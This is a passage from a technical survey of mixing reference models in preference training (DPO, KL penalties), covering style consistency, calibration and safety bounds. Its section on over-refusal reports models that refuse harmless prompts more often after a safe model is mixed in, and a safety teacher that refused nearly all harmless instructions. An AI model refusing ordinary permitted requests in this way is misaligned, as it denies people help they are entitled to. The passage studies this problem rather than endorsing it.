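Accuracy is an average score, so an exact arithmetic mixture with equal weights has the average accuracy of its members and cannot beat the best one. The geometric mixture can, and it did in three of these tests. One reason, which *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) gives for its success on visual puzzles, is that different members assign low probability to different wrong answers. A wrong answer becomes less likely in the mixture if even a few members give it a low probability.

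The Phi result needs caution because the approximation was poor there. It gave an arithmetic figure of 3.9%, when the exact figure would be 10.4%, and it may have distorted the geometric figure as well.

In the Qwen test on GSM8K and the Llama test on MMLU, one prompt was much better than the other, and the geometric mixture lost part of the better prompt's advantage. Chan and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that the geometric mixture helped mainly where both prompts sometimes succeeded. It gained little where one prompt succeeded and the other failed, which is what happens when only one reference has an ability. Two prompts for one model probably differ less than two separately trained models would, so these tests may understate how much of one reference's ability a mixture can lose.

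### Measurements of over-refusal

Chawla and colleagues, who mixed a small safe model into the openings of other models' responses, also measured how much this reduced helpfulness. The rise in Llama-3.1-8B's refusals mentioned earlier was measured on XSTest, which includes some prompts that a model should refuse. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose 855 prompts are all harmless, the same model's refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. It stayed near 20% when the mixing weight changed. Chawla and colleagues attribute these refusals to the safe model's tendency to refuse ambiguous requests.

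Accuracy hardly changed. A mathematics model went from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K, and a medical model went from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical questions. But the safe model influenced only the openings, so we can infer little from this test about what happens when a less capable model influences every step of a solution, as a reference does in preference training.

Problems other than over-refusal are also possible. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) describes how safety methods that adjust token probabilities can concentrate probability on a few common refusal words. The model may then repeat safe-sounding phrases and fail to end its response, even when refusing is appropriate.

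Distillation studies give mixed evidence on whether a student can learn caution without losing helpfulness. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) combined a safety teacher with the original model as a second reference. The student fully acquired neither the teacher's safety nor the original model's expressiveness, and the second reference mainly held back learning from the teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), by contrast, the safety teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet the student did not over-refuse. *SafeSteer* used localised distillation, which is more selective than matching an average of the two models everywhere.

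## Does a mixture keep a consistent style, and does it matter at what level one mixes?

If one reference writes formally and another informally, each of their responses has a consistent style. The arithmetic mixture keeps this consistency if it averages the probabilities of whole responses. The geometric and harmonic mixtures can lose it, as can an arithmetic average of the references' predictions at each token, which is how most practical methods combine models.

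### Mixing whole responses or single tokens

The formulas so far average the probabilities of whole responses. One can instead average the references' next-token probabilities at every step, using the same mixing weights throughout. According to Chan and colleagues, most methods for combining language models do this, and the resulting policy differs from the mixture of whole responses.

Di and colleagues work out how to write the arithmetic mixture of whole responses token by token. The next-token probabilities are still a weighted average, but after each token the weight of reference i becomes

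w_i · ref_i(text so far) / [w₁ · ref₁(text so far) + … + w_K · ref_K(text so far)]

This formula is Bayes' theorem, with the text so far as the evidence. If someone picked a reference at random, using the mixing weights, and had it write the response, the formula would give the probability that they picked reference i. Suppose the mixing weights are equal and the response opens with a phrase that the formal reference uses with probability 0.99 and the informal one with probability 0.01. The formal reference's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and then to 0.9999 after a second choice of this kind, so the mixture soon follows that reference almost completely.

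With fixed weights this doesn't happen, and the arithmetic mixture's guarantee about harmful responses no longer holds. Suppose a response is harmful only if it both names a dangerous substance and gives the amount to use. Reference A names the substance with probability 0.99 and gives an amount with probability 0.01, and B does the reverse. Each makes the two choices independently, so each is harmful about 1% of the time, and so is the arithmetic mixture of whole responses. If one averages the predictions at each choice with equal fixed weights, both probabilities become 0.5 and the response is harmful 25% of the time. A developer who wants the guarantee can pick a reference at random for each response and use it for the whole response.

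### How the geometric mixture takes continuations into account

For the geometric mixture, the two levels differ in when one rescales. The token-level method rescales the geometric averages to sum to 1 at every token, while the mixture of whole responses rescales once, over all responses. Di and colleagues show that in the second case the probability of a next token is proportional to

(geometric average of the references' probabilities for the token) × V

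Here V is found by taking the geometric average of the references' probabilities for each possible continuation after that token, then summing over all continuations. V is therefore the agreement F from earlier, applied to the rest of the response. If two tokens have the same geometric average, the mixture gives a higher probability to the one after which the references agree more about how to continue. Token-by-token averaging leaves out V, so it gives both tokens the same probability.

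V is hard to compute because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes for a similar sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ten tokens still to write, there are 10⁵⁰ possible continuations.

Chan and colleagues show what V contributes in a small experiment with GPT-2. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both physicists and authors. The token-level method gave too much probability to answers such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". This happens because generic first words like "a" are likely under both prompts, even when few of the complete answers that begin with them are likely under both. They then scored 200 answers under a third prompt that asked directly for someone who is both a physicist and an author. These scores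 had a correlation of 0.96 with the product of whole-response probabilities, but only 0.09 with the token-level product.

That example used only one pair of prompts, and accuracy differs less on ordinary tasks. When Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for the model Phi-4 on a word-sorting task, the token-level geometric mixture got 26.2% right, no more than the better prompt alone. Their approximation of the whole-response mixture got 28.5%. In a timing test with two other models, the approximation took about twice as long as token-level mixing.

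### When taking continuations into account does harm

V is higher when the references agree, even if they agree only because both are uncertain. Di and colleagues construct an example in which every token is either *a* or *b*, and *a* is the right first token. The expert reference has a mixing weight of 0.9 and picks *a* first with probability 0.99. If the first token is *a*, it keeps picking *a* with probability 0.99 at each step, but if the first token is *b*, it picks the rest at random. The other reference always picks at random.

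The table gives the probability of the right first token. Di and colleagues plotted values up to 40 tokens, and the values beyond that come from the same formula.

| Length of response in tokens | Arithmetic, whole responses | Geometric, whole responses | Geometric, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| 40 | 94% | 85% | 98% |
| 68 | 94% | 49% | 98% |
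| 100 | 94% | 11% | 98% |

After a wrong start, both references pick at random, so they agree completely. After a right start, their agreement on each further token is only 0.94. Each extra token therefore multiplies the geometric mixture's odds of a right start by 0.94, and at 68 tokens these odds fall below even. The mixture still ranks complete responses as the expert does. At 68 tokens, the all-a response is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as likely as any single response with a wrong start. But there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ responses with a wrong start, so their total probability is higher.

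A larger expert weight delays the reversal, which comes at about 700 tokens when the weight is 0.99. Di and colleagues prove that for any weight on the random reference strictly between zero and one half, there is an expert for which the reversal happens once responses are long enough. They suggest that this could help explain why distillation on a student's own responses sometimes becomes unstable when the responses are long. However, if the other reference also continued sensibly after a right start, as a real model probably would, V would not favour the wrong start. The reversal is therefore a risk when references agree more after a mistake than after a good start.

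Karan and Du (2025) describe a related confusion in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Sampling at a low temperature raises each token's probability to a power and rescales, which differs from raising the probabilities of whole responses to that power, though many people assume the two are the same. In their counterexample, one first token leads to a single response with probability 0.40, and another leads to two responses with probability 0.25 each. (These sum to 0.90, but rescaling them would not change the comparison.) Squaring the whole-response probabilities favours the first token, by 0.16 to 0.125, while squaring the token probabilities favours the second, by 0.25 to 0.16.

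Powers above 1 thus favour first tokens with a few likely continuations. In Di and colleagues' example, the random reference again only raises the expert's probabilities to the power of 0.9. Because this power is below 1, it favours first tokens with many unlikely continuations.

### The level that preference training uses

DPO mixes at the level of whole responses, because its loss uses the log-probabilities of complete responses, and a developer never has to compute V. The forward KL version also needs whole-response probabilities. A developer has to add up the token log-probabilities under each reference, convert each sum to a probability, and then average those probabilities. Averaging the probabilities at each token and then multiplying the averages would give a different reference.

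In reinforcement learning, the level at which the references are mixed depends on the implementation. The reverse KL divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences along text sampled from the policy. If training accounts for each token's effect on the penalties for later tokens, its ideal end point is the geometric mixture of whole responses. If it only reduces the divergence at each position separately, the end point is the token-level mixture. Two developers using the same references and mixing weights can therefore train towards different policies.

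### Ten choices of style

Suppose a response involves ten independent choices of style, such as whether to write "do not" or "don't". The formal reference chooses the formal option with probability 0.99 each time, and the informal reference chooses the informal option with the same probability. Each reference then keeps a consistent style in about 90% of its responses (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

The equal-weight arithmetic mixture of whole responses is also consistent 90% of the time. This mixture keeps any limit on a set's probability that the references share, and the responses that are formal throughout or informal throughout are one such set.

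In the geometric mixture, consistency almost disappears. At each choice, one reference gives the formal option probability 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, and the reverse holds for the informal option. The product of the two probabilities is the same for both options, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of choices are equally likely, and only two of them (0.2%) are consistent. Averaging the predictions arithmetically at each choice with fixed weights also gives 0.2%, since each option gets a probability of one half. The harmonic mixture is even less consistent. It makes exactly five formal and five informal choices in 97% of responses, because both references give those patterns the same probability.

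The next table shows how often a response is consistent if the formal reference has a larger mixing weight.

| Weight of the formal reference | Arithmetic, whole responses | Geometric | Arithmetic, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 78% | 32% |

The geometric mixture has only one column because mixing at either level gives the same result here. How well the references agree on the remaining choices does not depend on the earlier ones, so V is the same for both options.

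Real models do adapt to the text so far, as Kalai and colleagues noted. To include this, suppose the first choice sets the style of the response. A reference whose own style this is keeps to it with probability 0.99 at each later choice, and the other reference follows it with some lower probability. With equal mixing weights, responses are consistent this often:

| Probability of following the other's style | Arithmetic, whole responses | Geometric | Arithmetic, token by token |
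|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 74% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

If both references adapt fully to the style of the text so far, all three methods give consistent text. The risk of inconsistency is greatest for habits that a model keeps regardless of the preceding text. Preference training or fine-tuning on one kind of response could create such habits, and a developer can test for them by having each reference continue text that the other began.

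Even when each response is consistent, the arithmetic mixture does not have one style. With equal weights, half of its responses are formal and half informal, and users cannot predict which they will get. The style may also change within a conversation, because the mixing weights reset with each reply. If the references ignored the style of earlier replies, five replies in a row would share a style only about 6% of the time. A company that wants its assistant to have a recognisable voice may find this as bad as mixing styles within a reply.

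The geometric mixture does better when a sensible middle exists. Suppose sentences average 10 words in one reference and 30 in the other, and their lengths are normally distributed with the same spread. The geometric mixture's sentences then average 20 words with that same spread, a new and consistent style. The arithmetic mixture of whole responses still produces either short or long sentences throughout each response. A developer blending two degrees of the same trait might therefore prefer the geometric mixture, but writing in English and writing in French have no such middle.

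### Keeping style separate from content

A developer may also want style and content to be independent, so that an informal answer is as likely to be cautious as a formal one. Suppose reference A writes formally 90% of the time and gives cautious advice 90% of the time, while B does each 10% of the time. The two features are independent within each reference, so A is cautious in 90% of its formal responses and 90% of its informal ones. With equal weights, all three mixtures are formal half of the time and cautious half of the time, but they combine the two features differently.

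| Mixture | Cautious, among formal responses | Cautious, among informal responses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 82% | 18% |
| Geometric | 50% | 50% |
| Harmonic | 18% | 82% |

In the arithmetic mixture, a formal response probably comes from A, which is also the cautious reference. A user who gets an informal reply therefore also gets riskier advice. Some interfaces let users write the beginning of the reply, so a user could open in B's style and shift almost all the weight to the less cautious reference. The harmonic mixture creates the opposite link, because it favours combinations that neither reference makes very unlikely, which here are formal with incautious and informal with cautious.

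*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives a similar example in which two experts both consider two events independent. Arithmetic averaging makes the events dependent, while geometric averaging keeps them independent. The geometric mixture always preserves independence in this way when there are only two yes-or-no features and nothing else varies.

The geometric mixture can also fail to keep style and content independent when responses have a third feature. Suppose both references choose between formal and informal, and between cautious and incautious, independently and with even odds. They add a disclaimer with the same probability except in formal, cautious responses, where A adds one with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. Their agreement about the disclaimer is 0.2 for those responses and 1 for the other three kinds. The share of formal,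 cautious responses therefore falls from 25% to 6% in the geometric mixture, and style and content are no longer independent, even though both references gave them the same probabilities. This is the effect of V again. A token-level geometric mixture would keep style and content independent here if the disclaimer came last, because the later disagreement would not affect the earlier choices.

Pennock and Wellman prove that the geometric mixture always keeps a narrower kind of independence. If one feature is independent of some others given all the remaining features in every reference, the same holds in the mixture. The disclaimer example doesn't meet this condition, because even after learning whether a response has a disclaimer, one can still learn something about its content from its style.

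Pennock and Wellman show that no rule can preserve all the independence between features that the references share if it also meets three modest requirements. The rule must return the references' own distribution when they are identical, it must not always copy one of them, and it must make the relative probability of two responses depend only on the probabilities the references assign to those two. They adapted the proof from earlier work by Genest and Wagner, who took the result as a reason not to demand that a rule preserve independence at all.

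Elkin and Pettigrew report an argument for preserving independence. If a group's pooled opinion treats two events as linked although every member considers them independent, someone can offer the group a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose money on. A language model does not normally bet on its responses, so this argument has little force for reference policies. The practical reason to want independence is that users should be able to choose a style without changing the advice.

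### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. A language model's forecast could be the probability it assigns to an answer on a multiple-choice test.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated. The table compares equal-weight mixtures of their forecasts with the actual outcomes.

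| Forecasts | How often this occurs | All three mixtures say | The event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 6% |

When two forecasters both say 0.8, each has evidence that makes the event four times as likely as not. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) derives a product formula of this kind for experts whose opinions are independent once one knows whether the event occurs. No average can reach 94%, because an average never goes beyond the forecasts it combines.

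Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) state in *Combining probability forecasts* that any nontrivial arithmetic average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, meaning it stays too far from 0 and 1. The argument has three steps. Let P₁ and P₂ be two calibrated forecasts, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let P = w · P₁ + (1 − w) · P₂.

1. For a calibrated forecast, the average of Y times the forecast equals the average of the forecast squared. Among all cases with the forecast 0.8, for example, Y averages 0.8.
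2. The average of Y · P is therefore w times the average of P₁² plus (1 − w) times the average of P₂².
3. The average of P² is smaller than this by w(1 − w) times the average of (P₁ − P₂)². So P does not meet the condition in step 1 unless the two forecasts are always equal.

In the example, the average of Y · P is 0.340 and the average of P² is 0.311. The gap grows as the forecasters disagree more. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds the same relationship for a broad class of forecasts, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the negative result from yes-or-no events to other kinds of outcome. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the forecasts, then correct the result with a curve fitted to past cases.

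If the references are overconfident, an average that pulls their forecasts towards the middle may be better calibrated than any of them. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, therefore says only that a pool may become underconfident as its members grow more diverse. If two calibrated forecasters have exactly the same evidence and both give a probability of 0.8, their average of 0.8 is correct. Language models trained on much of the same text probably share some but not all of their evidence, and their probabilities alone do not show how much.

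An arithmetic mixture of whole responses preserves the calibration of confidence expressed in words, provided the mixing weights are the same for every prompt. Suppose each reference is right 80% of the time when it writes "I am 80% sure". The mixture takes each response, including its statement of confidence, from one of the references, so its statements of 80% are also right 80% of the time. This form of calibration is a condition on average scores, and the arithmetic mixture preserves such conditions.

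A geometric mixture of two calibrated references can be miscalibrated. Suppose both references output a stated confidence of 80% and give the same wrong answer, in the same words, with probability 0.20. One reference gives the right answer in one wording with probability 0.79 and in a second wording with probability 0.01, and the other reference has these two probabilities swapped. With equal weights, the mixture still outputs a stated confidence of 80%, but its answers are right only 47% of the time.

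## Do inherited properties survive the preference training?

Many inherited properties do not survive preference training. The guarantees so far apply to the mixed reference, but training then multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 0.1, a common setting, this can raise the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to 2%. DPO offers even less protection, because its loss includes the references' probabilities only for responses in the training pairs.

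### How far the reward can move the policy

With a reverse KL penalty, the best policy is π(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where ref is now the mixture. Let U be the unsafe set, and let all rewards lie between r_min and r_max. We can then bound the trained policy's risk in three steps.

1. For every response in U, exp(r(y)/β) is at most exp(r_max/β). The sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over U is therefore at most ref(U) · exp(r_max/β).
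2. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the mixture, so it is at least exp(r_min/β).
3. Dividing the sum over U by Z gives

π(U) ≤ ref(U) · exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

The odds of a harmful response also grow by at most this factor. They grow by exactly this factor if every harmful response has the highest reward and every harmless one has the lowest. The table shows this worst case for a mixture with a risk of one in a million and a reward range of 1.

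| Penalty strength β | Factor | Risk after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.8% |

A reward range of 1 is modest, because it means people prefer the best response to the worst only 73% of the time. If they prefer it 99% of the time, the range is 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the factor is about 10²⁰.

The worst case requires a reward that ranks harmful responses first, so a bound that accounts for how the reward scores those responses can be tighter. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the mixture's average reward, so r̄ can replace r_min in the bound, and the highest reward within U can replace r_max. If the reward model scores every harmful response at least 0.5 below r̄, training at β = 0.1 cuts the risk at least 148-fold. If it scores some harmful response 0.5 above r̄, the risk can rise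 148-fold. The outcome depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses that the mixture rarely gives, which may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

Preference training can also overturn inherited rankings. If the mixture makes y₁ 100 times as likely as y₂, a reward gap of β · log 100 in favour of y₂ (0.46 when β = 0.1) makes them equally likely, and a larger gap reverses the ranking. However, responses with zero probability under the mixture still have zero probability after training.

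Preference training can change a property that the reward ignores if the mixture links that property to one the reward affects. The earlier example mixed a formal, cautious reference with an informal, incautious one. If cautious responses receive 0.2 more reward than others and β = 0.1, training raises the share of formal responses from 50% to 74% for an arithmetic mixture, because its cautious responses are mostly formal. The share falls to 26% for a harmonic mixture and stays at 50% for a geometric one, where style and caution are independent.

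Forward KL gives much weaker protection. Suppose a harmful response has reward 1 and a mixture probability of one in a million, and every other response has reward 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy under a forward KL penalty gives the harmful response 90% of the time, and would do so even if the mixture never gave it. Cutting the other responses to a tenth of their probability adds only 0.1 · log 10, or about 0.23, to the penalty, while the harmful response raises the expected reward by 0.9. The arithmetic mixture keeps the references' shared limits on harm, but the forward KL penalty that leads to it does not pass them on to the trained policy. A developer can instead use the arithmetic mixture as the reference in an ordinary reverse KL penalty, where the bound above applies.

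### Mixing before or after training

A developer with several references and one reward could mix the references and then train, or train once with each reference and then mix the results. For the geometric mixture, the order makes no difference, as the vaccine example showed. Training with reference i alone gives ref_i(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_i. The geometric average of these policies is

g(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / (Z₁^w₁ · … · Z_K^w_K)

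The reward factor appears exactly once because the mixing weights sum to 1. The constants Z_i are the same for every response, so rescaling removes them.

In the other two mixtures, the constants Z_i change the mixing weights. The arithmetic average of the trained policies is proportional to exp(r(y)/β) times the sum of (w_i/Z_i) · ref_i(y), so it equals the result of training with an arithmetic mixture as the reference, with weights proportional to w_i/Z_i instead of w_i. For the harmonic mixture, the same calculation gives weights proportional to w_i · Z_i. Z_i is largest for the reference whose responses already get the most reward.

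The difference can be large when only one reference has the rewarded ability. Let reference A give a correct proof with probability 0.5 and reference B with probability one in a million, with a reward of 1 for the proof and 0 for the only other response. At β = 0.1 and with equal weights, the proof has these probabilities:

| Mixture | Mix, then train | Train, then mix |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.99% | 51% |
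| Geometric | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Harmonic | 6% | 99.8% |

Training with B alone raises the proof's probability only to 2%, so an average of the two trained policies stays near one half. If the policies are instead mixed arithmetically before training, the mixture already produces A's proof a quarter of the time, and training then raises that probability above one half. The numbers would be the same for a harmful response that the reward model overrates, so in that case training before mixing would be safer for an arithmetic mixture.

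The geometric mixture gives the same result in either order, which is the external Bayesianity mentioned earlier. Genest, McConway and Schervish credit the term to Madansky (1964) in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986). Genest had already proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that, under certain regularity conditions, no other pooling method has this property. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that the weights must sum to one. With weights of 1 and 1, for example, the reward would count twice.

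Some statisticians doubt that a pool needs this property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an objection by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution is not one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. For reference policies, the property is useful in practice because it lets a developer who has trained with each reference separately try new mixing weights without training again. The result matches what training on the mixture would have produced, as long as each run came close to its ideal end point.

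The property also requires every reference to receive the same reward. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out the same limit for likelihoods. If each reference i has its own reward r_i, the geometric mixture of the trained policies equals the result of training with G as the reference and the averaged reward w₁ · r₁(y) + … + w_K · r_K(y). *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* defines a weaker property, generalised Bayesianity, for pools in which some combined likelihood can replace the separate ones. Averaging weakens each reward. If a developer trains one of two references for safety and the other for helpfulness, then mixes them equally, each reward acts at half strength, as if its β had doubled.

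### What DPO takes from the references

For each training pair, the DPO loss depends on the mixture only through its log-odds, which are the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The next table shows the calculation for one pair with two equally weighted references. It gives the mixtures' log-probabilities before rescaling, which does not affect the log-odds.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Log-odds |
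|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | −10 | −12 | +2 |
| Reference 2 | −30 | −26 | −4 |
| Arithmetic mixture | −10.7 | −12.7 | +2 |
| Geometric mixture | −20 | −19 | −1 |
| Harmonic mixture | −29.3 | −25.3 | −4 |

The arithmetic mixture almost exactly follows the reference that assigns the text the highest probability, here reference 1, and the harmonic mixture follows the one that assigns it the lowest. Reference 1 makes the preferred response 485 million times as likely as reference 2 does, and the rejected one 1.2 million times as likely, so reference 2 adds practically nothing to an arithmetic average. Even if reference 1 has a mixing weight of 0.001, the arithmetic log-odds are 1.999, whereas the geometric log-odds fall to −3.99.

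The likelihood a reference assigns to the text may have little to do with how well it ranks the two responses. For example, if reference 1 belongs to the model family that generated the responses, it will probably assign both a higher likelihood.

The choice of mixture matters most when people's preference is weak. DPO's ideal policy has log-odds equal to the mixture's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. If 73% of people prefer the first response, the gap is 1, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy's log-odds are +12, +9 and +6 under the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic mixtures, so all three favour the first response. If only 52.5% prefer it, the gap is 0.1 and the log-odds are +3, 0 and −3, so the arithmetic and harmonic mixtures lead to opposite rankings.

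Dividing each log-probability by the response's length before averaging restores some mixing. If both responses are 20 tokens long, the references have per-token log-odds of +0.1 and −0.2, and the three mixtures have +0.01, −0.05 and −0.11. But these mixtures are no longer averages of whole-response probabilities, so the earlier guarantees do not apply to them.

The references also do not affect the direction of the update from a given pair. Each update changes the parameters to raise log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), and its size is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the DPO margin. The references appear only in m. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a policy that starts as a copy of reference 1, σ(−m) is 0.50 for the arithmetic mixture, 0.43 for the geometric one and 0.35 for the harmonic one. A safer mixture can therefore shrink or enlarge an update, but no mixture can reverse an update that makes a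 harmful response more likely.

The data can also outweigh the mixture entirely. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected responses in each pair are independent draws from two distributions:

π(y) is proportional to ref(y) · (frequency of y among preferred responses / frequency of y among rejected responses)^(1/β)

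If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference, the reference cancels out and the policy copies the distribution of preferred responses. At smaller β, training amplifies small flaws in the data. Suppose that 1% of the mixture's responses are harmful, and that labelling mistakes leave harmful responses as 2% of the preferred responses and 1% of the rejected ones. If this 2:1 ratio holds for every harmful response, the ideal DPO policy at β = 0.1 gives a harmful response 92% of the time.

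### What Multi-DPO aims at

Le and colleagues compare their method with Multi-DPO, the weighted sum of separate DPO losses. To find its target for one pair, let s be the policy's log-odds, L_i the log-odds of reference i, and p the share of people who prefer y⁺. The expected loss is

−Σ w_i · [p · log σ(β(s − L_i)) + (1 − p) · log σ(−β(s − L_i))]

where Σ sums over the references. Its derivative with respect to s is β times the difference between Σ w_i · σ(β(s − L_i)) and p. At the minimum,

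w₁ · σ(β(s − L₁)) + … + w_K · σ(β(s − L_K)) = p

Each σ term is the preference probability that the policy implies relative to one reference. Multi-DPO therefore matches the average of these probabilities to people's actual preference. With the geometric mixture, DPO averages the references' log-odds first and applies σ afterwards. Because σ is nearly linear over short distances, the two methods differ noticeably only when the references' log-odds are far apart. The table gives the target for s at β = 0.1 and p = 73%, for the pair above and for the same pair with all log-probabilities multiplied by ten.

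| References' log-odds | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Multi-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −4 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9.2 |
| +20 and −40 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 18.6 |

Multi-DPO's target matches none of the three mixtures, and no other fixed reference would reproduce it either. In the second row, subtracting the reward gap divided by β from the target's log-odds leaves implied reference log-odds of 8.6. These would be −10 if people had no preference between the two responses, whereas a real reference policy's log-odds don't depend on what people prefer. This agrees with Wu and Echarghaoui's remark that Multi-DPO does not come from any KL-regularised objective.

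With three references, the targets for different pairs can contradict each other. The table shows a case where people like all three responses equally, the mixing weights are equal and β is 0.1.

| Pair | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Multi-DPO's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 against 2 | 40 | 40 | −80 | 29 |
| Response 2 against 3 | 40 | −80 | 40 | 29 |
| Response 3 against 1 | −80 | 40 | 40 | 29 |

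No policy can favour 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, which is Condorcet's paradox again. Training therefore can't fit all three preferences, and the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The geometric mixture has log-odds of 0 for all three pairs, which a policy can match.

Multi-DPO limits the influence of a single extreme reference. Suppose three references have equal weight and two responses are equally liked. Two of the references have log-odds of 0 for these responses, while the third gives the first response an ever lower probability relative to the second. The geometric log-odds then fall without limit, but Multi-DPO's target never falls below −11 at β = 0.1. This limit would protect an ability that one reference lacks, but it would also weaken the ability of a single safe reference to rule out a response.

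### Responses missing from the pairs

A mixture's low probability for a harmful response has no effect on the DPO loss if that response never appears in the training pairs. For example, a mixture might give a good answer 50% of the time, a poor answer almost as often, and a harmful answer once in a million. If every training pair compares the good answer with the poor one, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives the good answer 90% of the time and the poor one 10% therefore has the same loss as a policy that gives the good answer 0.9% of the time, the poor one 0.1%, and the harmful one 99%.

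Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, frame the problem as one of coverage, meaning how well the training data represents the responses a policy might give. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy. Global coverage holds, for example, if the model that writes the responses for the pairs gives every possible response at least some fixed, nonzero probability. Without it, a DPO policy can end up infinitely far from its reference in reverse KL, even though DPO derives from a reverse KL penalty. Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which concerns policies close to the reference, because it measures the penalty on the policy's own responses. A policy that began to give harmful answers would produce some of them during training and incur the penalty.

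*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* extends the global coverage requirement to mixtures. In its reinforcement learning algorithms, the mixture generates the responses that people compare. Le and colleagues, like Wu and Echarghaoui, train on existing public datasets instead. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that what matters for such datasets is the coverage of whichever model generated the responses. Adding references changes the penalty but doesn't add responses to the dataset.

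Kim and colleagues also compare fixed data with data collected during training. In their simplified model, any method that uses only responses from the starting policy needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the error in the learned parameters. If the current policy generates new responses for people to compare in each round, the number grows only like log(1/ε), because each round brings data closer to the target. For an error of 0.01, these terms are 10,000 and 4.6.

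Full coverage doesn't guarantee that DPO learns the desired reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and unlimited data in which DPO does so if most pairs compare responses 1 and 2, but can learn the opposite if the proportions are different.

Pan and colleagues prove that if training can adjust each response separately, the probability of a response that appears in no pair stays the same to a first approximation. Training with a mixture still starts from a single model, so on responses outside the data the policy keeps that model's probabilities instead of moving towards the mixture's. If a second reference responds more cautiously than the starting model to some kind of request, that caution has no effect on how the policy responds to such requests unless the pairs include them.

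In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this after single training steps and found that paraphrases of the preferred response also became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. But over longer training, the probability of the preferred response often falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses both fell, even on test data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the lost probability can go to responses outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely before training.

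Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it can make training do the opposite of what was intended. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word reply. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. They explain that the network represents each token by a vector, and the update moves the model's output along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtraction cancels much of what the two words share, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

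Training a model to prefer refusals can also make it refuse less. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then trained it to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. A developer who builds pairs from the responses of two safe references would get many pairs with two refusals, so combining safe references could make the trained model less safe even if the mixture were perfectly safe.

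Song and colleagues argue that displacement is desirable when all the responses in the data are mediocre and the model can generalise from them to better ones, since the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses must then fall for better responses to become more likely. Razin and colleagues prevented the damage from displacement by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar internal representations, by a length-adjusted measure. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Adding a loss term that directly rewards imitating the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

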